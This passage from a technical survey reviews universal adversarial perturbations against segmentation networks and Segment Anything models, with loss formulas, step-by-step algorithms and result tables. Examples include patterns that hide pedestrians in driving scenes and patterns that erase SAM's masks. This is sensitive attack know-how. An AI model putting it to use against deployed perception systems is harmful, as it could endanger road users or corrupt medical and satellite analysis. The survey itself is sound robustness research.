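Metzen and colleagues chose the tile size and ω partly from results on the same validation images that produced the 92% and 86%, so those two figures may make the attack look slightly better than it is.

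### Other streets and later networks

Metzen and colleagues also added the Cityscapes patterns, without further training, to images from CamVid, the other collection of driving scenes. This provides a check on images that played no part in the earlier choices.

| At 10/255 | Cityscapes validation | CamVid |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with the static target's class | 91.0% | 78% |
| Pedestrian pixels hidden | 92% | 84.5% |
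| Background pixels preserved | 86% | 79.6% |

They describe this as a small decrease. That is fair for hiding pedestrians, but the share of pixels that missed the static target more than doubled, from 9% to 22%. The attacked network also stayed the same, whereas on PSPNet, as the previous section described, the static pattern still did great damage but no longer produced the street scene the attacker wanted.

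Metzen and colleagues left open whether other architectures would be less vulnerable. Maag and colleagues later ran both attacks on five newer networks, three convolutional and two based on transformers. Across the attacks in their study, the transformers, especially SegFormer, were often more robust, but none was immune. They measured the share of wrong pixels, which doesn't show how closely each output matched the attacker's target.

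An untargeted universal attack gives a clearer comparison. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) computed universal patterns at a budget of 12.75/255 for two other architectures trained on driving scenes. The patterns reduced the mIoU of an FRRN network from 50.3% to 6.0% and that of a DeepLabv3+ network from 39.4% to 3.6%.

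For a model combining two DeepLabv3+ networks, the universal pattern reduced mIoU to 1.1%, while image-specific perturbations reduced it only to 2.8%. The best image-specific attack can't be weaker than a universal one, so ten steps per image evidently weren't enough to find the best perturbations.

### No attack in the physical world

Metzen and colleagues wrote that their method does not directly allow a physical attack, because the attacker has to add a precise amount to each pixel value after the camera has recorded the scene. Their pattern meets one condition for a physical attack, since it doesn't depend on the image, but they left the other conditions to future work. They noted that other researchers had deceived face recognition systems with physical objects, but that nobody had yet presented a practical attack on an automated driving or surveillance system.

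The experiments also used an undefended network, as Mummadi and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the 2017 attack, later pointed out. The attacker had the network's weights. The method in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) still requires them and cannot compute a pattern through black-box access.

Some researchers have since turned to visible patches for physical attacks. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) call image-wide perturbations impractical for physical use and instead compute a patch that covers 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. They tested the patch only by inserting it into digital images and list physical experiments as future work.

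## How else can a universal perturbation be built?

The averaged-gradient method of Metzen and colleagues needs images like the ones under attack, and it adjusts the pattern's pixel values directly. Other researchers have since done without the images, trained a second neural network to output the pattern, or replaced the loss with one better suited to segmentation. Most of this work predates 2025 and was tested on convolutional networks.

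### Without training images

Each layer of a segmentation network outputs numbers, called activations, which are large where the layer detects a feature such as an edge or a texture. Mopuri and colleagues look for a pattern that makes many layers respond strongly to features that aren't there. Each layer's false responses feed into the next, and the errors add up until the output is wrong. The search for this pattern doesn't involve classes or labels, so it also works on classifiers and on networks that estimate depth.

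The attacker minimises this loss, with a budget of 10/255:

L(δ) = −log( ‖l₁(δ)‖ · ‖l₂(δ)‖ · … · ‖l_K(δ)‖ )

- lᵢ(δ) is the set of activations in layer i when the network receives the pattern alone, with no image underneath.
- ‖ ‖ is their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares.
- K is the number of layers the attacker uses. These are the convolutional layers or, in very deep networks, mainly the last layer of each block.

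Because the loss uses a logarithm, doubling any layer's activations lowers it by log 2, about 0.69, whether their size starts at 1 or 100. If the attacker added up the sizes instead, going from 100 to 200 would count a hundred times as much as going from 1 to 2, and the layers with the largest activations would dominate. Mopuri and colleagues found that using the product of the sizes gave stronger patterns than using their sum.

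Many values in the pattern soon reach the limit of +10 or −10, and clipping then cancels any further step in the same direction. When the share of values at the limit stops growing, the algorithm halves every value in the pattern. This keeps their proportions but lets them all change in either direction again.

"Data-free" is a slight exaggeration, because Mopuri and colleagues test the pattern on 1,000 unrelated images to decide when to stop. For networks trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class, they used photographs from ImageNet. The test images do not affect the gradients.

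A weakness of the method is that the network receives only values between −10 and +10 while the attacker is making the pattern. A real image has values up to 255, and a pattern that strongly activates the network by itself may have little effect when added to one. Mopuri and colleagues therefore tried adding the pattern to synthetic noise with the same average as the training images and nearly all its values between 0 and 255. They also tried adding it to real training images, still without labels. The table gives the generalised fooling rate, which is 1 minus the mIoU between the network's maps before and after the attack.

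| Network | Random noise | Pattern alone | With synthetic noise | With all training images | With images that have less background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 14.3% | 80.2% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| FCN-8s | 9.2% | 49.4% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| DL-VGG | 10.7% | 55.9% | 59.0% | 44.8% | 66.7% |
| DL-RN101 | 8.8% | 37.1% | 35.6% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Even when made without image data, the pattern changes the output of FCN-8s about five times as much as random noise does. The attack is much weaker on DL-RN101, whose encoder has 101 layers, than on FCN-Alex, whose encoder is a small early classifier. Classifiers show the same trend, as patterns made without data have a fooling rate of 85% on CaffeNet and 30% on ResNet-152.

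Adding data did not steadily increase the fooling rate in Mopuri and colleagues' results, although they write that it did. On DL-VGG, the pattern made with all the training images was clearly weaker than the one made with synthetic noise. They attribute this to background covering 65% of the pixels in the training images, which meant the pattern was optimised mostly to corrupt background. When they kept only the 2,833 images that are less than half background, the pattern improved on every network except DL-RN101. Choosing those images requires some knowledge of what is in them, although an attacker could get this from the network's output.

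The attack looks less severe when measured by mIoU against the reference masks. The patterns made with synthetic noise reduced mIoU from 46.2% to 10.4% on FCN-Alex, but only from 65.5% to 39.1% on FCN-8s and from 74.9% to 58.7% on DL-RN101. An attacker with no relevant images can therefore seriously degrade some networks, while others remain mostly usable.

Later data-free attacks have mainly targeted classifiers. *TRM-UAP* (2023) maximises the ratio of positive to negative activations instead of their overall size. It does this only in the early layers, whose features depend less on the training data. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses the universal pattern itself as a source of training samples.

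### Training a network to output the pattern

In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues leave the pixel values to a generator, the kind of network introduced earlier. To make a universal pattern, they proceed as follows:

1. Fill an image with random numbers and use this same image throughout.
2. Pass it through the generator, which outputs a pattern.
3. If the largest value exceeds the budget, shrink the whole pattern until it fits. With a budget of 10, the values 20, 10 and −5 become 10, 5 and −2.5, whereas clipping would give 10, 10 and −5.
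4. Add the pattern to training images and run them through the attacked network.
5. Compute the loss and use a backward pass to adjust the generator's weights. The attacked network's weights stay fixed.

After training, the attacker saves the final pattern and no longer needs the generator. For a targeted attack, the loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy between the network's output and the map the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, it is minus the logarithm of the cross-entropy with the correct map. An attacker without labels can instead push each pixel's prediction towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

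Poursaeed and colleagues attacked FCN-8s using Metzen and colleagues' static target, a Cityscapes street map. The table gives the share of pixels in validation images that took the target's class.

| Budget | Averaged gradients, one pattern | Generator, one pattern | Generator, a pattern per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 80.3% | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| 10/255 | 91.0% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| 20/255 | 96.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

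Poursaeed and colleagues point out that the generator outperforms the other universal method at most budgets. But the two never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them hardly matters for this target. Allowing a new pattern for each image makes a bigger difference, especially at the smallest budget.

A generator can also be trained against several networks at once, using a weighted sum of their losses. In a test on classifiers, a pattern made against both VGG-16 and VGG-19 fooled ResNet-152, which was not used in training, on 54.1% of images. Patterns made against only one of the two fooled it on 52.2% and 49.0%, so adding the second network helped only a little.

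Another way to improve transfer is to attack the early layers. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) trained generators against classifiers and left segmentation to future work. Its follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Generated Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Image Classification and Segmentation* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2022), covers both. It adds a loss on low-level features because these tend to be similar across networks.

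### A generator that needs the image

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, feed the image itself into the generator. They want false segmentations that look plausible, so they try removing pedestrians and riders, adding pedestrians, and moving pedestrians.

To remove a person, they set the target for each of the person's pixels to the class that the network ranked second. If the network gives a pixel a probability of 0.7 for "person", 0.2 for "car" and 0.1 for "road", the target is "car". This is quicker than Metzen and colleagues' method of looking for the nearest pixel of another class. While the generator learns to make perturbations, a second branch learns to segment the clean image, on the theory that both tasks depend on the same knowledge of where things are. Without this branch, the share of target pixels hidden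 on Cityscapes dropped from 74.7% to 62.9%.

At a budget of 10/255, the full version left 91.4% of the other Cityscapes pixels unchanged. Adding people was easier and turned 91.3% of the chosen pixels into "person", while moving them succeeded on 67.7%.

With a weight of 0.99 on the pedestrians, the universal pattern from 2017 hid more of their pixels, 83%, while preserving the same share of the background, 91%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different copies of the network and different targets, but it suggests that a generator doesn't necessarily benefit from having the image as input. The generator's size matters a lot. The one behind the 74.7% figure had 4% as many parameters as the attacked network, and Chen and colleagues report more than 96% for one with about twice as many parameters as the network.

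They also report success rates of 93% to 97% when a generator trained on one set of street scenes attacks a network trained on another. These figures are hard to interpret because they don't separate hidden pixels from preserved ones. If pedestrians cover 1% of an image and every pixel counts equally, an attack that changes nothing scores 99% because it preserves all the other pixels.

The attack is fast, since each image needs only one forward pass through the generator, but it isn't universal because the pattern changes with the image. An attacker has to intercept each image, run the generator on it and add the resulting pattern before the image reaches the segmentation model. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 133 to 336 milliseconds per image for their own image-specific generators on a graphics card of the time, while a camera that delivers 20 images a second leaves 50 milliseconds for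 each.

### Attacking pixels and frequencies

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *PB-UAP*, return to adjusting one pattern directly. They argue that earlier universal attacks on segmentation were adapted too closely from attacks on classifiers, and didn't deal with the way a segmentation model uses context to correct local errors. Their attack looks for the pattern that makes this sum as large as possible over the training images:

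CE( f(x + δ), y ) + MSE( f(x + δ), f(x) ) + k · MSE( φ(x + δ), φ(x) )

- CE is the cross-entropy with the correct labels y. It gives different weights to the pixels that the network still gets right and those it already gets wrong.
- MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. In the middle term it compares the outputs of the network's last layer with and without the pattern.
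- φ removes the fine detail from an image and keeps its low frequencies, meaning the broad areas of light and colour. Song and colleagues compute it with a wavelet transform.
- k is the weight of the low-frequency term, which they set to 1.

The first two terms, called dual feature separation, push the output away from both the correct labels and the network's original prediction. This is meant to break the relations between classes that help the network recognise a scene. The last term, low-frequency scattering, disturbs broad areas as well as edges and textures, so that the damage is harder for the network to smooth out.

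Because the transform is linear, φ(x + δ) − φ(x) equals φ(δ), so the low-frequency term doesn't depend on the image, apart from clipping. It rewards patterns with broad patches rather than fine grain. With the simplest wavelet, φ replaces each block of two by two pixels with its average. A chessboard pattern therefore scores zero, as in the earlier resizing example, while a block of four +10s scores the maximum. A pattern of +10 everywhere would also score the maximum, but it would only brighten the picture, so the other two terms have to determine where the patches go. Broad patches should also survive resizing better than a chessboard does, although Song and colleagues did not test this.

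They attacked three architectures, each with a small encoder (MobileNet) and a larger one (ResNet50), at a perturbation size of 10/255. On Pascal VOC they compared their attack with five earlier methods, and the table shows the strongest of the five for each network. All figures are mIoU.

| Network | VOC, clean | VOC, best earlier attack | VOC, PB-UAP | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, PB-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
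| PSPNet, MobileNet | 66.7% | 33.3% | 10.5% | 56.9% | 6.0% |
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | 71.6% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 60.6% | 8.6% |
| DeepLabv1, MobileNet | 53.5% | 24.4% | 9.7% | 56.5% | 6.6% |
| DeepLabv1, ResNet50 | 58.9% | 34.0% | 14.3% | 60.3% | 8.7% |
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet | 70.6% | 40.7% | 12.2% | 61.9% | 3.2% |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet50 | 71.4% | 49.8% | 18.8% | 64.7% | 4.4% |

A network that labelled every pixel of a VOC image "background" would score about 3%, because one of the 21 classes would have an IoU of roughly 0.65 and the rest would have 0. PB-UAP brings networks' scores much closer to this level than the earlier methods do. The networks with the larger encoder kept more of their accuracy in every case.

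The size of the lead is less certain. Two of the five rival attacks, SegPGD and TranSegPGD, were originally image-specific, and the comparison includes neither the averaged-gradient method nor the generators of Poursaeed and colleagues. Those generators had already reduced FCN-8s to 4.0% on Cityscapes at the same budget. The run of another baseline, Fast Feature Fool, may not have worked properly. This forerunner of the data-free method left DeepLabv1 at 53.49% and 58.90%, practically the same as without an attack, whereas even random noise lowered a network's score by about half a percentage point or more in the tests by Mopuri and colleagues.

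Song and colleagues also report strong transfer between the three architectures. They tested this only with MobileNet encoders, which have closely related early layers, so transfer to a very different encoder could be weaker.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Images needed | Labels needed | Model access | Aim | One pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients (Metzen and colleagues) | 1,700 to 2,975 street scenes | No | Weights | Targeted | Yes |
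| Over-activation (Mopuri and colleagues) | None for the gradients, 1,000 unrelated ones for deciding when to stop | No | Weights | Untargeted | Yes |
| Generator with random input (Poursaeed and colleagues) | Street scenes for training | Only for one version of the untargeted attack | Weights | Either | Yes |
| Generator with image input (Chen and colleagues) | Street scenes for training, then every image under attack | Yes, for the segmentation branch | Weights, during training | Targeted | No |
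| Pixels and frequencies (Song and colleagues) | VOC or Cityscapes images | Yes | Weights | Untargeted | Yes |

An attacker who has no labels can use the network's own output instead. All of the methods need the weights of some model, so a black-box attacker has to compute the perturbation on another model and rely on it transferring to the target.

### Transformers since 2025

Recent semantic segmentation models often replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with transformers, which let every part of an image influence every other part. Universal attacks now mostly target promptable models. Examples include Zhou and colleagues' attack on SAM 2, their later attack on models that accept phrases, and the attack in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*. Zhou and colleagues warn that their SAM 2 method may not carry over directly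 to conventional segmentation models, which output class labels as well as masks.

Little seems to have been published on universal perturbations against transformers that assign a class to each pixel. The closest match is OmniPatch, the visible patch by Aggarwal and colleagues. They train it first against SegFormer, a transformer, and then jointly against SegFormer and PIDNet-S, a convolutional network. The two networks' gradients often push the patch in opposite directions, so the loss includes a term that rewards agreement between them.

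The patch reduced SegFormer's mIoU from 74.3% to 67.8%. This is a modest white-box result, since SegFormer was one of the networks used to train the patch. On four convolutional networks not used in training, the patch reduced mIoU by 7 to 15 percentage points. A random patch barely lowered SegFormer's mIoU, so the damage comes from the patch's design and not just from covering part of the image.

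OmniPatch is also only partly universal. Aggarwal and colleagues use the same patch on every image but choose its position separately for each one, on or near the poles that SegFormer detects in the clean image. The attacker therefore needs the image and a forward pass through SegFormer before placing the patch.

*SegTrans* (2025) also attacks conventional segmentation models, but it aims for transfer, altering a given image so that models other than the one used to compute the changes also fail on it. It keeps only parts of the image's context while computing the changes, so that they depend less on how that model uses the whole scene. Neither paper shows how well a faint, fixed pattern would work on a transformer.

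### Medical scans and satellite images

The evidence on medical images mostly concerns classifiers. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) tested universal patterns on the diagnosis of skin cancer, diabetic eye disease and pneumonia, using seven network architectures, and found the networks vulnerable. A follow-up, *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, showed that an attacker doesn't need medical images to make the pattern. Hospitals rarely release scans, so developers often adapt a network trained on everyday photographs, and an attacker can then use everyday photographs too.

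Attacks on medical segmentation exist, but universal ones are hard to find. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* attacks a U-Net, a common design for medical segmentation, using at most 500 queries. The paper does not present the result as a universal perturbation. The over-activation method would be an obvious one to try on a U-Net, since it needs the network's weights but no patient data.

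In research on satellite and aerial images, "universal" can mean something else. Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, attack both scene classification and semantic segmentation, and they use the word for altered images that fool many different models. They compute the change separately for each image:

1. Blend ten images from different categories into one.
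2. Change the image under attack so that the early layers of a substitute model respond to it much as they respond to the blend.
3. At the same time, raise the cross-entropy with the correct label.

Xu and Ghamisi's perturbations are image-specific, although they transfer between models. Xu and Ghamisi have published the altered images as a test set called UAE-RS. Anyone can use it to test a new model, but it provides no pattern to add to a new satellite image.

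*Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) looks for a single pattern, apparently to attack scene classification. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) includes an overview of attacks in the field. It lists two on segmentation, SASS and its variant MSASS, and describes them as stealthy, not universal. It therefore seems to be an open question whether one faint pattern could make a segmentation model miss buildings or roads in most satellite images.

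## Can one perturbation defeat Segment Anything for every prompt?

The attacks described so far target models with a fixed list of classes, so an attacker can choose a false output, such as a street without pedestrians, and compute how far the model's output is from it. SAM has no such list. It outputs one number per pixel, positive if the pixel belongs to the indicated object and negative otherwise, so the same pixel's sign can change from one click to the next.

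The attacker also doesn't know where the user will click or draw a box. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels allows over a million possible single clicks and about 270 billion possible boxes. A universal pattern therefore has to work across both images and prompts.

Three universal attacks on SAM appeared in 2023 and 2024. They show that one faint pattern can ruin most of SAM's masks for both click and box prompts, but none shows that one pattern works for every prompt.

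### One embedding behind every mask

All of SAM's masks for a picture depend on one embedding (see the first section). According to Mintun and colleagues, a click or a box enters the model as a position plus a learned code for the type of prompt. The prompt therefore indicates where the object is, and the mask decoder gets all its information about what the picture shows there from the embedding.

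When Mintun and colleagues used SAM to label its own training collection, SA-1B, they prompted it with a regular grid of 32 by 32 clicks on each image. All 1,024 clicks use the same image embedding, so a pattern that corrupts that embedding can spoil every mask at once. A rough mask used as a prompt may be an exception, because it also carries information about the object's shape. The three attack papers test clicks and boxes, but not rough masks.

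Earlier attacks on SAM targeted the final mask for one image and one prompt. Croce and Hein point out that such an attack may fail when the user picks a different prompt. Attack-SAM, one of these earlier attacks, transferred better to new clicks when it optimised the perturbation against more clicks, up to 400. Attacking the embedding does not require choosing any clicks.

### Pushing the embedding away from its clean value

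Croce and Hein look for the pattern that moves the embeddings of many images as far as possible from where they started:

maximise Σᵢ ‖ φ(xᵢ + g(δ)) − φ(xᵢ) ‖²

- φ(x) is the embedding of image x.
- g stretches the pattern δ to the size of the image.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the two embeddings. If an embedding had only two numbers and the pattern moved it from (3, 4) to (−1, 1), the squared distance would be 16 + 9 = 25.

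The formula contains no prompt, mask or label. To make the pattern, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose 100 random images from SA-1B.
2. At each step, draw 10 of them, add the current pattern and run the encoder.
3. Compute the gradient of the squared distance for each image, scale the 10 gradients to the same length and add them up. The scaling gives each image a comparable influence, whereas in the 2017 method an image with a large gradient counts for more.
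4. Change the pattern by a step of 1/255 and clip it to the budget of 8/255.
5. Repeat this 500 times, which takes 5,000 gradient computations.

The search can start from a little random noise but not from a pattern of zeros, where the distance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

Croce and Hein first tried the pattern in SAM's "segment everything" mode, which places a grid of clicks on the image and keeps the best masks. On most new images SAM returned almost no masks, and on some it returned many small ones that matched no object. Training the pattern on a second set of 100 images gave similar results.

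To measure the effect on ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, they made new patterns from 100 of its images, using 100 steps instead of 500. They tested the patterns on 100 other images with 589 objects, clicking once on each object at the point farthest from its edge. Without an attack, the mIoU was 59.9%.

| Budget | mIoU, image-specific | mIoU, universal | Universal drop as a share of the image-specific drop |
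|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 16.7% | 59.0% | 2% |
| 2/255 | 11.6% | 45.1% | 31% |
| 4/255 | 9.4% | 20.1% | 79% |
| 8/255 | 7.3% | 11.2% | 93% |

The gap between the universal pattern and image-specific perturbations narrows most between 2/255 and 4/255, but the universal pattern at 4/255 still does less damage than an image-specific perturbation at 1/255. Croce and Hein expect that more training images, more steps or larger batches would improve the universal pattern.

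The results for the universal pattern cover only single-click prompts, although its objective may be independent of prompts. Croce and Hein tested box prompts only with image-specific perturbations, and even those couldn't completely erase the correct mask when the box contained the whole image.

The shared target also disappears if SAM encodes a picture more than once. An optional mode cuts the image into several crops, segments each one and combines the results. In this mode, SAM sometimes still found several objects, especially small ones, despite an image-specific perturbation that was very effective in the normal mode. Croce and Hein suspect that a cropped piece of the perturbation is weaker because all parts contribute to its effect. Computing the perturbation on random crops made it more effective against this mode, but they did not try this with a universal perturbation.

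### Centring the attack on the pattern

In *SAM Meets UAP*, Han and colleagues first tried a more obvious method. They saved SAM's mask for each clean image and trained one perturbation to push the mask for the perturbed image away from it, using a different training image at every step. They limited the perturbation to 10/255 and tested it with random clicks on 100 new SA-1B images.

Their mIoU compares SAM's masks before and after the attack, so an attack with no effect would score 100%. Random noise reduced it to 87.0% and the pattern reduced it to 59.5%. When they used the same image at every step, the score for that image fell to 0.0%. They concluded that the changing images were to blame, because each new image brings a new clean mask to move away from and the goal keeps shifting. (Readers of the paper should know that it often calls image-specific attacks "image-independent".)

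Han and colleagues therefore replaced this image-centred objective with one centred on the pattern. They borrowed it from contrastive learning, a way of training an encoder without labels by making some embeddings more alike and others less alike. Here the encoder stays fixed, and the attacker adjusts the pattern instead. The method uses three kinds of input:

- The anchor is the pattern alone, which the attacker feeds to the encoder as if it were a picture.
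- The positive sample is the same pattern added to a random photograph. Its embedding should be similar to the anchor's.
- The negative samples are 100 random photographs without the pattern. The anchor's embedding should be unlike theirs. Because the encoder never changes, the attacker can compute these embeddings once and store them in a list called a memory bank.

The attacker minimises this loss:

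L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / ( exp(q·k₊/τ) + Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ) ]

- q, k₊ and kᵢ are the embeddings of the anchor, the positive sample and the i-th negative sample, all scaled to length 1.
- q·k is then the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
- τ is the temperature, which sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The default is 0.1.

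If the anchor has a similarity of 0.5 to the positive sample and to all 100 negative samples, the fraction is 1/101 and the loss is 4.6. Han and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.87 for positive pairs and 0.34 for negative pairs with a finished pattern. If every pair had exactly these values, the fraction would be about 0.67 and the loss 0.4. The encoder responds to the finished pattern in much the same way whether or not there is a photograph underneath.

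This pattern reduced the mIoU to 15.0%. The result depends heavily on how the attacker makes the positive sample:

| Change to the pattern that gives the positive sample | mIoU after the attack |
|---|---|
| Cropping and resizing | 85.1% |
| Adding random noise | 81.1% |
| Cutting out a square | 75.5% |
| Shifting the colours | 61.6% |
| Adding a photograph | 15.0% |

The first four versions are all weaker than the image-centred attack, which reached 59.5%, so contrastive learning alone doesn't explain the improvement. The successful version is the only one that trains the pattern on top of a photograph, as the attacker will use it. The negative samples also matter, since the mIoU was 38.9% with only one negative sample.

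Han and colleagues call their pattern truly universal because the loss contains no prompt, but they report numbers only for click prompts. For box prompts they show example pictures. The masks in these became larger and blurrier, whereas with clicks they shrank. An enlarged mask can still be fairly accurate. If an object covers 100 pixels and the new mask covers those plus 50 others, the IoU is 100/150, or 67%. The pictures therefore don't show how well the attack works against boxes.

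### Reversing the mask

*DarkSAM*, the work of a group that later attacked SAM 2 and SAM 3, returns to the final masks. Its attacker has SAM's weights but neither SAM's training data nor the pictures that users will submit. The paper calls this setting "quasi-black-box", although it is white-box in the usual sense. The steps are:

1. Take a training image, give SAM ten random clicks or ten random boxes, and merge the resulting masks. The merged mask covers the main objects, so the attack depends less on any single prompt.
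2. Add the current pattern and run SAM again. Push the output towards −1 inside the objects and towards +1 outside them.
3. Change the image's fine texture as much as possible while leaving its broad areas of light and colour alone.
4. Adjust the pattern accordingly, clip it to the budget of 10/255 and continue with the next image.

The second step, the spatial objective, uses mean squared error as its loss. If SAM outputs +6 for a pixel inside an object and −4 for one outside, the squared errors are (6 + 1)² = 49 and (−4 − 1)² = 25. A perfect attack would bring both to zero. The mask would then contain everything except the object, so its IoU with the object would be zero.

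The third step is the frequency objective. It rests on a finding by other researchers that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. The attacker uses a wavelet transform to separate low frequencies from high ones and minimises this sum:

spatial loss + 0.1 · ( low-frequency change − 0.01 · high-frequency change )

This is the opposite of the frequency term in PB-UAP, which rewards broad patches. With the simplest wavelet, the chessboard pattern from the earlier resizing example would score best here, although resizing can erase it. The weights are small, so the spatial loss still strongly affects the result. *DarkSAM* reports that the frequency term makes patterns work better on datasets that weren't used to make them.

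The main tests use SAM with ViT-B, a smaller image encoder than the one Croce and Hein attacked. They cover ADE20K, Cityscapes, SA-1B and MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each dataset, the attacker makes the pattern from 100 images and tests it on 2,000. The table shows the mIoU against each dataset's own masks when the pattern is made from and tested on the same dataset.

| Test prompt and pattern | ADE20K | MS-COCO | Cityscapes | SA-1B |
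|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click, no attack | 65.4% | 62.8% | 50.7% | 77.2% |
| Click, pattern from clicks | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Click, pattern from boxes | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 11.0% |
| Box, no attack | 74.6% | 79.0% | 64.6% | 89.4% |
| Box, pattern from boxes | 4.9% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| Box, pattern from clicks | 27.6% | 53.7% | 9.2% | 27.4% |

SAM segments almost nothing when the perturbation is trained and tested on the same kind of prompt. A perturbation trained on boxes also works well against clicks. One trained on clicks is much less reliable against boxes, and on MS-COCO it leaves SAM with about two thirds of its accuracy for boxes. *DarkSAM* suggests that this is because boxes give fuller information about the object. The paper calls its attack "prompt-free", which is too strong because the choice of training prompts affects how well the attack works.

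Mixing the prompts largely solves this problem. A pattern made with five clicks and five boxes per image brought SAM's mIoU below 2% for clicks on all four datasets, and to between 1% and about 7% for boxes. Of the three attacks, this one provides the best evidence that a single pattern can defeat SAM for both clicks and boxes. Using more prompts doesn't always help. In a test with clicks on ADE20K, the attack weakened when the number of clicks rose above ten. The paper's possible explanation is that too many random clicks fill the merged mask with redundant information.

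The attack's strength also depends on the images used to train the pattern. A pattern trained on Cityscapes street scenes left an mIoU of 22.2% for click prompts on MS-COCO, compared with 0.9% for one trained on SA-1B. But SA-1B is SAM's own training set, which the attacker in this threat model isn't supposed to have. A pattern trained on MS-COCO is a fairer example, and it brought the mIoU for click prompts below 3% on all four datasets.

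The attack did less damage to a larger encoder, ViT-L. On ADE20K, it lowered mIoU for click prompts by 43.5 percentage points with ViT-L, compared with 65.0 with the smaller encoder.

### Do image-centred objectives fail?

Han and colleagues blame the failure of their first attack on the changing images. Croce and Hein's success doesn't fit that explanation, because their objective is also image-centred. It pushes each image's embedding away from that image's own clean embedding, and the images change at every step.

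One difference is that Han and colleagues' failed attack applies the loss to SAM's final mask for a prompt, which covers only the indicated object, while Croce and Hein use the distance between two embeddings, which depends on the whole image. Croce and Hein also combine ten images in every step and even out their influence. Han and colleagues describe replacing the training image at each step, so each step may undo part of the previous one.

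Embeddings may also be a steadier target than masks. Han and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.55 between the embeddings of two random photographs, so moving away from one embedding partly means moving away from the others. The masks of a dog in one picture and a window in another need not have anything in common. The successful pattern that Han and colleagues made also moves embeddings a long way. An image with the pattern has a similarity of only 0.40 to the same image without it, which is below the average for two unrelated photographs. The two attacks may therefore have much the same effect, even though they use different methods.

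*DarkSAM* complicates this explanation. It applies its spatial loss to final masks, handles one image at a time and still brings SAM's mIoU close to zero. Yet other losses adapted to universal attacks barely worked under the same settings. Attack-SAM lowered the mIoU for clicks on SA-1B by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 77.1 for DarkSAM. Using ten prompts instead of one can't fully explain DarkSAM's success, because the attack improved only gradually between one and ten.

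DarkSAM gives every image the same goal of negative mask values inside the objects and positive values outside. The failed attack by Han and colleagues only requires a mask that differs from the clean one, which can be achieved in many ways. The most likely explanation is that a universal pattern needs an objective whose steps push it in similar directions from one image to the next. Feature displacement, the contrastive loss and a fixed mask target can all provide this. If so, a test of one loss on SAM's masks is too narrow to show that image-centred objectives fail in general.

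None of the three papers tests this explanation directly. That would mean keeping the encoder, images, prompts, batch size and number of steps the same and changing only the loss. The published scores can't settle it, because the experiments differ in too many ways:

| Attack | Budget | Training images | Reference masks | mIoU for clicks, before and after | mIoU for boxes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
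| Croce and Hein | 8/255 | 100 from ADE20K | ADE20K's | 59.9% to 11.2% | Not measured |
| *SAM Meets UAP* | 10/255 | 100 stored photographs, plus others to add to the pattern | SAM's own, without the attack | 100% to 15.0% | Example pictures only |
| *DarkSAM* | 10/255 | 100 per dataset | Each dataset's own | 51–77% to 0.1–1.2% | 65–89% to 0.3–5.2% |

### From attacks to baselines

Work on SAM 2 and SAM 3 now uses the three attacks mainly as reference points. Later researchers have rerun only DarkSAM. It did limited damage to SAM 2, and on SAM 3 Wang and colleagues measured an average AP of 59.5% with its perturbation and 59.4% without any attack. They cite the other two attacks only as earlier work.

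The idea of displacing features has held up better than any of the original patterns. In Wang and colleagues' own attack on SAM 3, removing the term that displaces image features weakened the attack more than removing any other part of the loss. But Zhou and colleagues warn in their 2026 study of SAM 3 that attacks on features alone weaken when the prompt contains a lot of information.

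## Do universal perturbations work on video and text prompts?

SAM 2 adds a memory to the original SAM that carries an object from one video frame to the next. SAM 3 keeps that memory and adds a score for whether the thing named in a phrase is in the picture. Since October 2025, researchers have published four universal attacks designed for these models. The latest attacks leave SAM 3 with very little accuracy when the prompt is a phrase or a single click. For box prompts in video, the loss ranges from a little over half the accuracy to nearly all of it.

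### SAM 2's memory

In a video, the user normally prompts SAM 2 only on the first frame, and the model has to follow the object from there. Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, who presented the model in *SAM 2* (2024), feed it one frame at a time:

1. The image encoder turns the current frame into a grid of features.
2. A step called memory attention compares this grid with features stored from earlier frames and mixes in information from the ones that match.
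3. The mask decoder produces a mask from the mixture.
4. A memory encoder combines the frame's features with the new mask, and the result goes into the memory bank.

In simplified form, memory attention computes:

A = F + softmax( F · Bᵀ ) · B

- F is the current frame's features, and B is the stored features.
- F · Bᵀ measures how similar each position in the current frame is to each stored position.
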